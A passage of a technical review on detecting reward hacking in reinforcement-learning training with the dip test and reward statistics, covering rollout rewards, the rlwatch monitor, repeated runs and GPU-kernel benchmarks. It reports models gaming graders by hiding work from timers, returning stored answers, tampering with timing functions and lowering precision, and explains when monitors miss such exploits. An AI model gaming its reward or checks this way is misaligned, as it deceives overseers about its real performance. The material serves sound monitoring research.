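Testing prompts separately reduces the sample size the most. If an exploit appears in 17 rollouts, about one per prompt, none of the sixteen tests can detect it, but a test on the residuals just about can. Running sixteen tests also requires a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% significance level by 16 raises the critical value to about 0.15, so a group must contain at least five of a prompt's 16 rollouts to be detected.

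A gamed rollout raises its prompt's average reward, which pushes the honest residuals on that prompt below zero. If an exploit adds 5 points and four of a prompt's 16 rollouts use it, the honest residuals centre on −1.25 and the gamed ones on 3.75. If eight use it, they centre on −2.5 and 2.5. Pooling prompts with different shares of gaming therefore blurs both peaks. Subtracting the median instead of the mean keeps the honest residuals near zero as long as honest rollouts are a clear majority on each prompt.

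Subtracting each prompt's average reward can even create peaks. Rewards on easy prompts often bunch near the top of the scale with a tail below, so most residuals are slightly positive, while rewards on hard prompts often bunch near the bottom, so most residuals are slightly negative. For example, if rewards are pass-or-fail and two prompts have pass rates of 90% and 10%, the residuals are −0.9, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.9.

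The most serious problem is an exploit that every rollout of a prompt uses. Suppose all sixteen prompts are equally hard, but on eight of them every rollout games the scorer and earns about 8 instead of 3. The rewards would look exactly like those in the easy-and-hard example, so no test on the rewards alone could tell the two situations apart. Subtracting each prompt's average would remove the difference that the gaming caused. An analyst would need to know how those prompts scored earlier, or read a few of the rollouts.

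Training itself can widen the split between prompts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* found that some hard prompts improved while others fell to zero successes. Over 99% of the rollouts on those failing prompts ended normally with a final answer, so cut-off or badly formatted responses don't explain the failures. Most of these prompts still failed when the trained model started from up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning by the original model.

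### Sixteen prompts are not 256 independent draws

A batch contains only a few prompts, so its rewards can appear to have several peaks even if prompt difficulty has a single peak across the whole training set. Suppose a batch has 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and all rollouts on the same prompt earn the same reward. The batch then consists of 16 values, each repeated 16 times, and has the same cumulative curve and dip as those 16 values alone. For samples of 16 drawn from a uniform distribution, the median dip is about 0.08.

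The right critical value for such a batch is 0.116, because there are only 16 independent values. Software given all 256 numbers uses 0.033, and would reject unimodality almost every time. Real rollouts vary within a prompt, so the true error rate is between this extreme and the nominal 5%. It rises as the differences between prompts grow relative to the variation within them. An analyst can estimate it by simulating batches from single-peaked distributions, with the same number of prompts and the same variation between and within prompts, and counting how often the test rejects unimodality.

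Collecting rewards over more steps doesn't help much if the prompts repeat. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) trained a model on the same 1,024 maths prompts for ten steps in a row, with eight rollouts per prompt at each step, which produced 81,920 rewards. The design was meant to expose strong correlations between consecutive training steps on hard prompts, and the dip test's reference samples have no such correlations.

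### A jump in skill

Models can also improve abruptly. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the share of training problems on which a model passed every test stayed low for a long time and then surged. This happened with two model families, on tasks that included writing small programs and simulating bouncing balls. In one case, performance later collapsed.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a mix of short and long tasks. When each length is much harder than the one before, the reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then quickly becomes near-perfect. While it is near zero, a batch that pools the lengths contains tasks the model has mastered and tasks it almost never solves, so the batch's reward distribution can have two peaks at a single training step.

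Suppose a monitor keeps the last 200 rewards, 16 new ones arrive at each step, and the average honest reward jumps from 3 to 8 while the standard deviation stays at 1. When half the stored rewards come from after the jump, the dip is 0.0725, about twice the critical value of 0.037. The dip reaches the critical value when the new rewards make up about 30% of the total, and drops below it again when they pass 70%. The test would start to reject around the fourth step after the jump and stop around the ninth.

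Subtracting each step's average reward removes the second peak. Testing each step separately also avoids it, but leaves only 16 rewards per test. Both methods would miss an exploit that spread to every rollout within a step or two, because the rewards would shift just as they do when a model learns a new skill. A monitor should therefore also flag sudden changes in the average, and someone should read rollouts from before and after the change.

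If the average reward instead climbs slowly and steadily from 3 to 8 while the 200 rewards accumulate, the pooled density has a broad, nearly flat top and no valley. This shape is much closer to the uniform distribution than a normal curve is, so the false alarm rate rises from almost zero towards 5%.

### Image rewards when hacking began

In an appendix to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether simple reward statistics could reveal gaming in an image generator. They scored images with four reward models. CLIP and ICT measure how well an image matches its text prompt, and HPS and HP predict which images people prefer. Unlike GRPO, their training adjusts the generator directly along the reward models' gradients, but the generator can exploit scoring flaws in much the same way.

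They first generated 50 images for each of three prompts at step 300, after hacking had begun. The average CLIP scores were 0.22, 0.14 and 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04. The averages for the second and third prompts were more than four standard deviations apart, so pooling their scores would give two clear peaks if each prompt's scores were roughly normal. HPS would separate the first and third prompts by a similar distance, whereas the HP averages differed by less than one standard deviation. Whether a pooled batch shows two peaks can therefore depend on the reward model.

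Next they followed a single prompt through training, again with 50 images at each checkpoint. Human experts judged that hacking caused by HPS began at step 200. The table gives the average HPS score and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for each reward model. KL divergence measures how much a distribution differs from a reference distribution.

| Step | Average HPS score | KL, ICT | KL, CLIP | KL, HPS | KL, HP |
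|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2556 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 0.2528 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| 300 | 0.2448 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 0.2296 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 0.2238 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 11.3 |

Between steps 100 and 200, the average HPS score fell by only about a third of a standard deviation. The experts blamed this score, but someone watching it for a suspicious rise would have seen none. Ba and colleagues found no clear break in the standard deviations either. The KL divergence jumped at step 200, but it jumped for all four reward models at once, so the jump couldn't be used to identify the cause. By step 300 the divergence had fallen to about its earlier level or below, although the hacking continued.

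They conclude that simple reward statistics are not enough to detect hacking in image generation. The evidence for such a broad conclusion is weak, since they followed only one prompt over time. They also didn't test the shape of the distribution. A dip test on 50 images could have found a distant group only if that group contained at least seven images. If the hacking changed all the images to a similar degree, there would have been no second group.

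Their own solution uses a vision-language model to inspect the images. In training they used GPT-4o, which agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples.

### A monitor that runs the dip test

At least one public tool applies the dip test to rewards during training. rlwatch is an open-source Python library that watches training metrics and sends an alert when something looks wrong. Its documentation page *Reward hacking proxy* describes two checks for gaming, which run at every step after a 50-step warm-up:

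- The variance check measures the reward variance over the first 20 steps after the warm-up and keeps that figure as a baseline. It issues a warning when the variance exceeds three times the baseline, and a critical alert at six times.
- The dip test runs on a buffer of up to 200 individual rewards and issues a warning when the p-value is below 0.05. The documentation interprets two clusters as normal rewards and hacked ones.

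The documentation calls the variance check the primary signal. The dip test runs only if the user's code passes in the individual rewards. According to *Getting started*, the automatic connection to TRL, a popular training library, reads summary figures from the training log. The example for custom training loops passes the mean and standard deviation. Someone who follows these instructions will probably never run the dip test.

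It is also unclear which dip test they would get. According to the page on reward hacking, they would get the real test if a separate package is installed, and otherwise an approximation that is unreliable in borderline cases. The *FAQ* describes only the approximation and leaves the real test to a future version. The approximation needs to be checked on simulated samples before its results are compared with the critical values given here.

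### What 200 rewards can reveal

With the real test, 200 rewards are enough to detect a tight, distant group of at least 15 rewards (7.5% of the buffer). A gamed group as spread out as the honest rewards has to be much larger, about 30% of the buffer at a distance of five standard deviations. The test can usually detect two equal groups when they are four standard deviations apart, but not when they are three apart.

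The variance check can sometimes find rarer exploits. If a share ε of the rewards sits Δ standard deviations above the rest, and both groups have the same spread, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

An exploit that produces 2% of the rewards triples the variance if those rewards are about ten standard deviations from the rest, though the dip test would miss it. An exploit that produces 7.5% of the rewards triples the variance at a distance of about 5.4 standard deviations.

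But gaming can also reduce the variance. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a 347-step GRPO run in which the model gradually settled on the same safe response, a title followed by a link. Early in training, one group of eight rewards ranged from 0.21 to 0.48. Between steps 80 and 100, a typical group ranged only from 0.35 to 0.38. The variance had fallen about thirtyfold, while the average had barely changed, from 0.364 to 0.360. After step 100, all eight responses in each group were identical. A check for rising variance would not detect this, and neither would a search for a second peak, because identical rewards form only one.

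The dip test is close to useless as an alarm when rewards are 0 or 1. It gives a warning whenever the buffer contains at least 15 passes and 15 failures, so a model that genuinely improves from a 2% to a 98% pass rate will trigger it for most of the run. rlwatch's documentation mentions 0/1 rewards only as a reason to raise the variance threshold.

That threshold also gives odd results for 0/1 rewards, whose variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. If the pass rate is 2% during the baseline period, the variance triples when the pass rate reaches about 6%, and the critical alert follows at about 14%. Both increases are signs of ordinary learning. If the baseline pass rate is between about 9% and 91%, the variance can never triple, because its maximum is 0.25, so the check would miss any exploit, however common.

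### Testing at every step

If each step replaces 20 of the 200 rewards in a buffer, two consecutive tests share 180 rewards. One unusual set of rewards can therefore produce ten significant results in a row, which shouldn't count as ten separate confirmations.

Over 1,000 steps, the buffer turns over completely about 100 times. If the rewards came from a borderline distribution with a 5% false alarm rate, 100 separate buffers would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and the overlapping tests in between would add more. A distribution with a rounded peak would produce few or none. But steady improvement flattens the buffer's distribution, as in the example above, so a healthy run can spend a long time near the borderline.

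According to rlwatch's *Detectors* page, the default settings prevent the same warning from recurring within 100 steps and limit each run to 50 alerts. These limits reduce the number of messages but don't make a false alarm less likely. A stricter threshold reduces the chance of a false alarm. Dividing 5% by 100 gives a p-value of 0.0005, which raises the critical dip from 0.037 to about 0.055. The smallest detectable group grows modestly, from 15 rewards to 22. Because of the overlap, it would be safer to simulate the whole sequence of tests and set the threshold from the largest dip in each simulated run.

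A real second peak can have a benign cause, such as a mix of easy and hard prompts or a sudden gain in skill. A stricter threshold will not exclude these peaks, because their p-values will still be very small.

### Missing validation

The dip test appears to have no published validation as a detector of gaming during training. Pant and Yu apply it to the scores of whole runs to check claims about convergence. rlwatch's *Contributing* page requires unit tests and simulated failures for its detectors, but its documentation gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for reward hacking.

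Neither of rlwatch's demonstrations involves gaming. One uses synthetic metrics, and the TRL tutorial trains GPT-2, a small language model, to answer "YES" with a learning rate that is deliberately too high. In both, the alert is for a collapse in the variety of the model's outputs. The tutorial then suggests lowering the learning rate and treats the absence of alerts as a guarantee against false positives, but one run without alerts can't guarantee that. The tutorial's reward is either 0 or 1. If the script had passed individual rewards to the real dip test, a model learning to answer "YES" without gaming would have triggered a reward-hacking warning once the warm-up was over and the buffer held 15 successes among 200 rewards.

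The library's documentation is more cautious about the alarm for a steadily rising average reward. According to its page on *Reward mean drift*, the detector cannot distinguish gaming from legitimate learning, and users should read the model's outputs. The dip test has the same limitation. A proper validation would report how often the alarm sounded in runs with gaming and in comparable runs without it. Someone would need to have labelled the gamed rollouts without using their rewards.

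## Separate groups among repeated training runs

Rewards within one training run depend on one another because they share prompts and come from successive updates to the same model. Whole runs are trained separately, so their results are much closer to the independent draws that the dip test assumes. But runs are expensive, and Pant and Yu had only 16 or 30 for each of their main tests. Runs can also share a starting model, a batch of data or a type of hardware, so their independence still needs checking.

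### Early evidence from games

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari video games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. On Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with the A2C algorithm had two peaks. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when the scores of all ten agents were pooled. Averaging each agent's scores would therefore hide the split on Q\*bert but preserve the one on Space Invaders.

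In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, 250 times on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. They scored each run by its average return (total reward per episode) over 100,000 learning steps. About 70% of the runs clustered around a return of 20, which is no better than acting at random, and about 30% clustered around 250.

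No dip test was reported for these runs, but if 30% of them formed a tight group, the dip would be about 0.15, well above the critical value of 0.033 for 250 runs. The average of such a distribution is about 89, which is not typical of either kind of run. In about a third of experiments with three runs, all three would fail.

On a second task, Puddle World, the scores always had peaks near −600 and −200. With smaller learning steps, the peaks stayed in place but more runs scored near −200, the better peak. A change in settings can therefore affect how often training succeeds without changing the typical score of a successful run.

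### Eighty copies of one language model

The clearest case of separate groups comes from ordinary language model training, without reinforcement learning. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, with random values. They repeated this with 80 seeds and trained every copy on the same mix of web news and multiple-choice questions. The questions, which made up 10% of the mix, came from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and professional subjects.

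The copies had to relearn the answer format before they could score marks for what they knew. One cluster ended near 0% accuracy because those models did not give valid answers. The other reached at least 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies failed. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. The split appeared between these two proportions, where the data were enough for some seeds but not others.

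Accuracy alone would be weak evidence for two groups, because it has a threshold built in. Suppose a grader takes a model's most probable next word as its answer. A model that gives "The" a probability of 0.40 and the correct letter 0.35 on every question would score 0%, but swapping those probabilities would raise its score to 100%. A small difference between runs could therefore produce a large difference in accuracy and make a single cluster of similar models look like two.

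Loss has no such threshold. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so in this example it would move only from 1.05 to 0.92. Zhao and colleagues ran the dip test on the loss of the 80 models and got a p-value below 0.001. By Bauer and colleagues' formula, 80 runs need a dip of about 0.08 to reach that level. Two tight groups would have a dip that large only if the smaller one held at least 13 runs.

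A logarithm is also a nonlinear transformation, so it can change the number of peaks, but it cannot produce two clusters by turning nearly identical models into passes and failures. The runs' general training loss had a single smooth peak across seeds, so the low group had missed one particular skill rather than failed to train.

Zhao and colleagues also describe clusters in the loss that do not appear in accuracy, especially among poorly performing models and in a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence for the larger model is weaker because the appendix gives 20 seeds per data mix for those plots, and a plot of 20 values can easily show a bump by chance. All the copies of each model took their remaining layers from one pretrained network, so the results describe what can happen from that starting point. The same limit applies to reinforcement learning runs that all start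 from one language model.

In another of their experiments, small models learned to turn English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules gave the right answer on the training questions, but they differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct rule moves "does" and the simpler rule moves "doesn't".

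With six-layer models and a training mix that favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 runs scored 100% on new sentences for which the two rules give different answers, and some scored 0%. The dip test on the loss was again significant. Models following either rule score about 100% on questions like those used in training, so a distribution of training scores would not have shown the two groups.

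### Two groups in a simulated market

Pant and Yu apply the dip test directly to reinforcement learning runs. Their rule, that a claim of two clusters needs a p-value below 0.05, gave these results in its two worked cases:

| Algorithm and environment | Runs | Dip | p-value | Their description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3, PlatformEcosystem | 16 | 0.142 | 0.0036 | Bimodal convergence |
| MADDPG, PlatformEcosystem | 16 | 0.139 | 0.0050 | Bimodal convergence |
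| M3DDPG, PlatformEcosystem | 16 | 0.088 | 0.349 | High-variance unimodal |
| ISAC, joint venture | 30 | 0.055 | 0.88 | High-variance unimodal |

PlatformEcosystem simulates a market with one platform and several developers who depend on it. MATD3, MADDPG and M3DDPG are related algorithms that train one policy for each participant. The investigation began when Pant and Yu extended an earlier study with new seeds and found that returns had fallen by 59% to 93%. The pooled scores seemed to form two clusters, one at about 2,500 to 3,400 and one at about 42,000 to 117,000, with nothing in between. A fourth algorithm, LOLA, showed a similar fall, but the account of the case includes no dip test for it.

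With 16 independent runs, the critical value is 0.116, so the first two results are clearly significant. The pooled scores appear to have more than one peak, but bimodal convergence also requires runs of the same setup to split between two end states.

The fall is large enough to raise doubts. The original study had seven seeds, and the extension added three. Adding three positive scores to seven can lower the average by at most 30%, so a fall of 59% or more means that the new runs were compared with the old ones rather than pooled with them, or that something besides the seeds had changed. Pant and Yu suggest that the original runs came mostly from the high cluster and the new ones from the low cluster. That could happen by luck, but a difference between the two batches would produce the same pattern.

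The number of runs is also unexpected. The pool combines three versions of the reward, and ten seeds under each version would give 30 runs, not 16. The paper does not give the breakdown, but seven original runs under one version plus three new seeds under all three would make 16. If that was the breakdown, the old and new runs differed in reward as well as in seed.

Suppose six of the seven old runs were in the high cluster and only one of the nine new runs was. If cluster and batch were unrelated, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about 0.6% of the time. A table of clusters against batches would show whether a split like this happened, and the underlying training data are public.

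#### Could the reward version create the clusters?

The same behaviour can receive different scores under the private, cooperative and integrated rewards. The private reward is the agent's own payoff, the cooperative reward is the average payoff of all the agents, and the integrated reward is the agent's own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs. If two agents each earn 100 and the weight is 0.75, the integrated reward is 175 before any further adjustments, and the other two are 100.

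This change of scale is probably too small to explain the clusters by itself. In the group of environments that includes PlatformEcosystem, private returns were typically about 31% lower than integrated ones, but returns in the high cluster are at least twelve times those in the low cluster.

But the reward version can also determine whether training works at all. On ApacheProject, a simulation of an open-source project, all 13 MADDPG runs under the integrated reward and all 13 under the cooperative reward broke down and returned invalid numbers, while all 13 under the private reward produced valid scores. PlatformEcosystem's low-scoring runs returned valid numbers, so they did not fail in the same way. Still, if one reward version usually led to poor results on PlatformEcosystem and another to good ones, pooling them would produce two clusters even if the scores under each version had a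 single peak.

#### Could training length create them?

In ApacheProject, MADDPG and MATD3 averaged about 210,000 under the private reward after 600,000 training steps and about 643,000 after a million. Scores after a million steps ranged only from about 622,000 to 660,000. If the shorter runs were similarly consistent, pooling eight runs of each length would bring the dip statistic close to its maximum of 0.25, but the two groups would reflect only the difference in training length.

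The released data include runs of both lengths. The account of the PlatformEcosystem case does not give the length of its runs, so run length may have differed between the original study and the extension. A threefold gap like ApacheProject's would not explain the difference between scores of 3,400 and 42,000, but a longer run might if learning sped up late.

Shared seeds are a further problem, because nine runs made from three new seeds under three reward versions would not be fully independent. In a separate experiment on ApacheProject, Pant and Yu found that runs with the same seed had identical returns at step 60, whichever of the three algorithms, reward versions and learning rates they used. If the seed alone determined which cluster a run joined, the pool would contain only ten independent outcomes. The critical dip for ten outcomes is about 0.14, roughly the same as the dips for MATD3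 and MADDPG.

A fair test would use the same reward version and training length for every run, with a different seed each time. Until such a test is done, the two significant results support a second peak in the pooled scores, but not the claim that identical training recipes lead to two end states.

### When 16 or 30 runs show no second group

Pant and Yu acknowledge that M3DDPG's scores appear to form two clusters, and the dip test cannot rule this out. With 16 runs, three runs grouped tightly together and far from the rest would give a dip of only about 0.094. The observed dip was 0.088, so M3DDPG could have had a small, completely separate second group.

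The contrast with MATD3 may depend on only one or two runs. Suppose five MATD3 runs and three M3DDPG runs landed in the smaller cluster. With tight clusters, the dips would be about 0.156 and 0.094, and only the MATD3 dip would be significant. But if runs of both algorithms were equally likely to land there, a total of eight would be split at least this unevenly about two-thirds of the time. Different dip test results therefore do not show that the algorithms behave differently.

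In the 30-run case, Pant and Yu measured effort rather than reward: how hard agents tried to take value from a simulated joint venture between Samsung and Sony, averaged over the last tenth of training. The average was higher at one setting than at a neighbouring one, and they wondered whether some runs had settled at a high value while the rest stayed near zero. The dip was 0.055 and their p-value was 0.88, so they withdrew the idea of two groups and called the result a high-variance unimodal phenomenon. The formula of Bauer and colleagues gives a p-value of about 0.70 for that dip, which leads to the same decision.

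Withdrawing the claim was reasonable, since a dip of 0.055 is slightly below the median for 30 uniform draws. But it was not reasonable to call the distribution unimodal, because a separate group of three runs, a tenth of the total, at a distant second value would also have produced a dip of about 0.05. Six more tests at other settings, each with at least 22 runs, gave p-values between 0.147 and 0.993 and have much the same limitation.

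Even under ideal conditions, a test can often miss a group. If 20% of runs belonged to a tight, distant group, a test would reject unimodality about 40% of the time with 16 runs and about 57% of the time with 30. If the group made up only 10% of runs, both rates would fall to about 7%. Groups that overlap or spread out are even harder to detect.

Pant and Yu's rule allows a non-significant result to be described as either "high-variance unimodal" or "consistent with unimodality, further investigation required". Only the second description follows from the test. It would be more informative if it also gave the smallest group the sample could have detected, which is four in a sample of 16 runs or six in a sample of 30.

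Other researchers are less strict about the threshold. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of a model that clicks and types on a computer screen, describes a dip test with ten runs and a p-value of 0.07 as rejecting unimodality. Pant and Yu's rule would keep that claim out of the text. A mixture of two components, with peaks near 0.09 and 0.80, also fits the scores much better than a single component, but mixture comparisons can favour two components when a single group has an unusual shape. Two groups are therefore plausible, but more than ten runs would help settle the question.

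### Why runs of one recipe separate

Even when a second group of runs is real, it may have nothing to do with gaming. Some runs may have learned the task while others did not, some may have become unstable, or the setups may have differed unintentionally.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), six of the eight runs with the best training schedule "escaped" and scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on held-out equations, while the other two stalled. Stalled runs in this setup solved mostly the easiest class of equations and got stuck repeating short cycles of steps on new ones. The high-scoring runs could solve more equations, so treating high scores as suspicious would have flagged the wrong runs.

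Instability can separate runs after they have learned a task. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models* (2026) studies agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed on one task, but none collapsed on another task, Reacher, with the same eight seeds.

Using the same seed does not guarantee the same outcome on different graphics cards. One seed's return peaked at 99 and finished at −32 on an RTX 3080, but peaked at 168 and finished at 158 on an RTX 5090. The comparison does not identify what caused the collapse. If half of a set of runs used one card and half used another, an effect of the hardware could be mistaken for chance. The validation loss, which measures how well the learned model predicts new data, kept improving while the returns collapsed, so it did not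 reveal the problem.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click*, a computer-use study, compared three separately drawn batches of training data, each with eight seeds. The batch made a large difference to the results, while the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation. Most of the remaining variation came from the batch and from differences between runs that neither factor explained. Someone who gave each run a fresh batch and labelled the runs by seed might attribute to the seed a split that the data caused.

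Large differences between runs do not always form groups. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents learned to reach goals on an eight-by-eight grid, and their success rates ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds. The best 14 runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.39, with no gap wider than 0.06 between consecutive runs, so any cutoff within that range would separate runs with nearly the same success rates.

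Reward hacking can also split runs into groups, and runs that hack may score much like runs that learned the task. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a code-writing model with ten seeds and no penalty for hacking. Seven runs passed 90–100% of the visible tests, two collapsed to zero, and one run that did not hack passed 8.3%. The dip statistic for these ten pass rates is about 0.136, with a p-value of roughly 0.07 by the formula of Bauer and colleagues, so with this few runs even a gap this wide is only borderline evidence of separate groups.

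Here the high group was gaming, and all seven of its runs had a pass rate of only 1.7% on the full set of tests. The low group was mostly runs where training failed, and its one honest run had a pass rate of zero on the full set. In the equation-solving runs, the high group had learned the task. Only the models' results on problems or tests beyond those that produced the high scores distinguish the two high groups.

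## Gamed outcomes that stand apart by score

Kernels are small programs that run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Writing a fast kernel takes expert work, so several research groups have trained or prompted language models to do it. The task is a good place to look for a separate group of gamed outcomes because the score is continuous and an expert can read the code to see how a kernel got its score.

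The usual score is the speedup, the reference program's running time divided by the new kernel's. If the reference takes 6 milliseconds and the kernel takes 2, the speedup is 3×. A grader first checks that the two programs give the same outputs, within a small tolerance. Many studies use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks whose reference programs are written with PyTorch, a library for neural networks.

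In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward of 0 for each incorrect kernel and 0.3 plus the speedup for each correct one. Failures score 0 and correct kernels score above 0.3, so the rewards can have two peaks without any gaming. A search for gamed kernels should therefore test only the speedups of kernels that the grader accepted.

### Very large speedups

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on KernelBench. In their initial version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) ran work that the timer did not measure, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18×. With a corrected timer and other safeguards, the average speedup was 3.12× and the median was 1.42×.

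If 18× was the average over all 250 programs, and the other 168 averaged 3.12×, then the 82 gamed programs averaged about 48×, far above a typical ungamed result. But Li and colleagues don't give the individual speedups, so a few very large values might account for most of the difference. Their fastest program under the corrected timer reached 120×, so the two groups may also have overlapped.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents write kernels for parts of large language models. In early runs on the Fused MoE task, some apparent speedups exceeded 1,000× because the grader reused inputs and the kernels returned stored answers instead of recalculating them. After Luo and colleagues banned returning stored answers, the final kernel reached a speedup of 92.68×.

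In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened their grader by fixing the inputs. One kernel scored 5,309× by storing its result, but it scored 20× on new inputs.

### Raw speedups and log speedups

Speedups are ratios, so it is natural to take their logarithm, which spaces 1×, 10× and 100× equally. For a single task, choosing between speedups and runtimes doesn't affect the dip after taking logs, because the log speedup is the log of the reference's runtime minus the log of the kernel's. Log speedups and log runtimes are therefore shifted mirror images.

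The choice between raw and log speedups can change the number of peaks. If $g$ is the density of the log speedup, the density of the speedup $s$ itself is

$$f(s) = \frac{g(\ln s)}{s}$$

Dividing by $s$ spreads a group of high speedups over a wide range and flattens its peak. The slope of $f$ is zero where $g' = g$, and that of $g$ where $g' = 0$, so the two curves peak in different places and may have different numbers of peaks. A clear second peak in log speedups can disappear in raw speedups. Taking logs can also remove a very slight second peak from the raw speedups.

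The following hypothetical calculation is based on figures from Li and colleagues. Suppose 168 honest programs have a median speedup of 1.42×, and their log speedups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, close to the spread implied by the corrected quartiles of 1.17× and 2.25×. Suppose the log speedups of the 82 gamed programs are also normally distributed, and their speedups average about 49×. For 250 results, the 5% critical value of the dip statistic is about 0.033.

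| Standard deviation of gamed log speedups | Median gamed speedup | Dip, log speedups | Dip, raw speedups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43× | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 1.0 | 30× | 0.020 | below 0.001 |

Only one of the four dips is above the critical value. If the gamed speedups are tightly grouped, the test would almost certainly reject a single peak in the log speedups but usually miss the second peak in the raw speedups. If they are more spread out, it would usually miss the gamed group on either scale, even though a third of the programs are gamed and their average speedup is about 30 times the honest average.

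The real dips between the groups were probably smaller, because the real results had a longer upper tail that would partly fill them. That longer tail is also why the honest programs in this calculation average 1.6×, about half the corrected average of 3.12×.

Li and colleagues also standardized their rewards and capped them at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean to limit how strongly training reinforces a suspicious result. As with GRPO advantages, a dip test should use the values from before this step.

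### Honest kernels with extreme speedups

A cutoff of 1,000× would have caught the early Fused MoE exploits but failed on another task in the same study, the TopK Indexer, which selects the 2,048 most relevant positions in a text. Luo and colleagues report an average speedup of 1,101× on this task, with a range of 107× to 5,366× across the 128 test inputs. When a text has no more than 2,048 positions, the kernel can select them all and skip the scoring, while the reference program still scores them.

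The evidence that this kernel is legitimate is good but incomplete. Its outputs had to match the reference exactly, and detailed profiling shows where the time went. But no person reviewed the code, and the official contest result that Luo and colleagues cite covers only Fused MoE.

Differences in input length alone could also create two peaks. The 69 shorter inputs had speedups of 477× to 5,366×, and the 59 longer ones had speedups of 107× to 756×. If each range covers about four standard deviations of log speedup, the two centres are roughly three standard deviations apart. The distribution would then have two peaks and a dip statistic of about 0.02, less than half the critical value for 128 results. With the same kernel and several thousand similar inputs, the test would probably reject unimodality.

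Legitimate runs can still differ in score when the task and inputs are fixed. Budanaz and colleagues had two models repeat four tasks 20 times each, at two levels of sampling randomness. On one task, a model used four different algorithms, and its speedups ranged from 0.51× to 100×. A run that uses a much better algorithm can therefore score as far from the others as a run that uses an exploit.

Reading the code doesn't always settle whether a high score came from gaming. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found three KernelBench tasks for which the correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 skipped the intended calculation and returned zeros, reaching speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. No test of the outputs could reject these answers, because they were correct for every input. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks because the speedups came from a flaw in the benchmark.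 *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) excludes one of the same tasks as a loophole, but calls the shortcut arguably a valid optimization. Results like these would form a real cluster, but whether they count as gaming depends on the rules of the task.

### A limit set by the hardware

The cut points described earlier all come from the sample. For GPU kernels, the hardware offers another option, because a chip can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 kernel tasks, calculate the shortest possible runtime for each task:

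$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations needed}}{\text{peak calculations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes to move}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

One of their examples moves about 126 megabytes of data and does about 427 calculations per byte. On an NVIDIA B200 GPU, moving the data takes at least 0.016 milliseconds and the calculations take at least 0.06. The two can overlap, so the minimum total time is 0.06 milliseconds.

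If a kernel appears to finish sooner than the estimated limit, it skipped some of the work, the timer missed some of it, or the limit is wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore treat such a result as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit. If the reference program for this task takes 0.6 milliseconds, a legitimate speedup cannot exceed 10×.

A cut at the hardware limit can identify a single gamed kernel, whereas the dip test could detect gaming among 250 results only if at least 17 gamed ones formed a tight, distant group. The limit also stays fixed as gaming becomes more common, while a cut estimated from the rewards, such as an antimode or an equal-posterior threshold, moves.

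Each task also gets its own cutoff, because a speedup depends heavily on how slow the reference program is. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit (0.10 on log scales). A kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

However, the limit misses any exploit whose apparent speedup stays within it. If a legitimate kernel for the same task takes 0.2 milliseconds, its speedup is 3×. Hiding half of its work from the timer would raise the apparent speedup to 6×, well below the maximum of 10×.

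Lin and colleagues flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking. The flags came from checks while the kernels ran and from a language model that reviewed the code, so the count doesn't tell us how many beat the hardware limit. The four most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less numerical precision than the task required | 259 |
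| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 |
| Hiding work from the timer | 100 |
| Returning stored answers | 67 |

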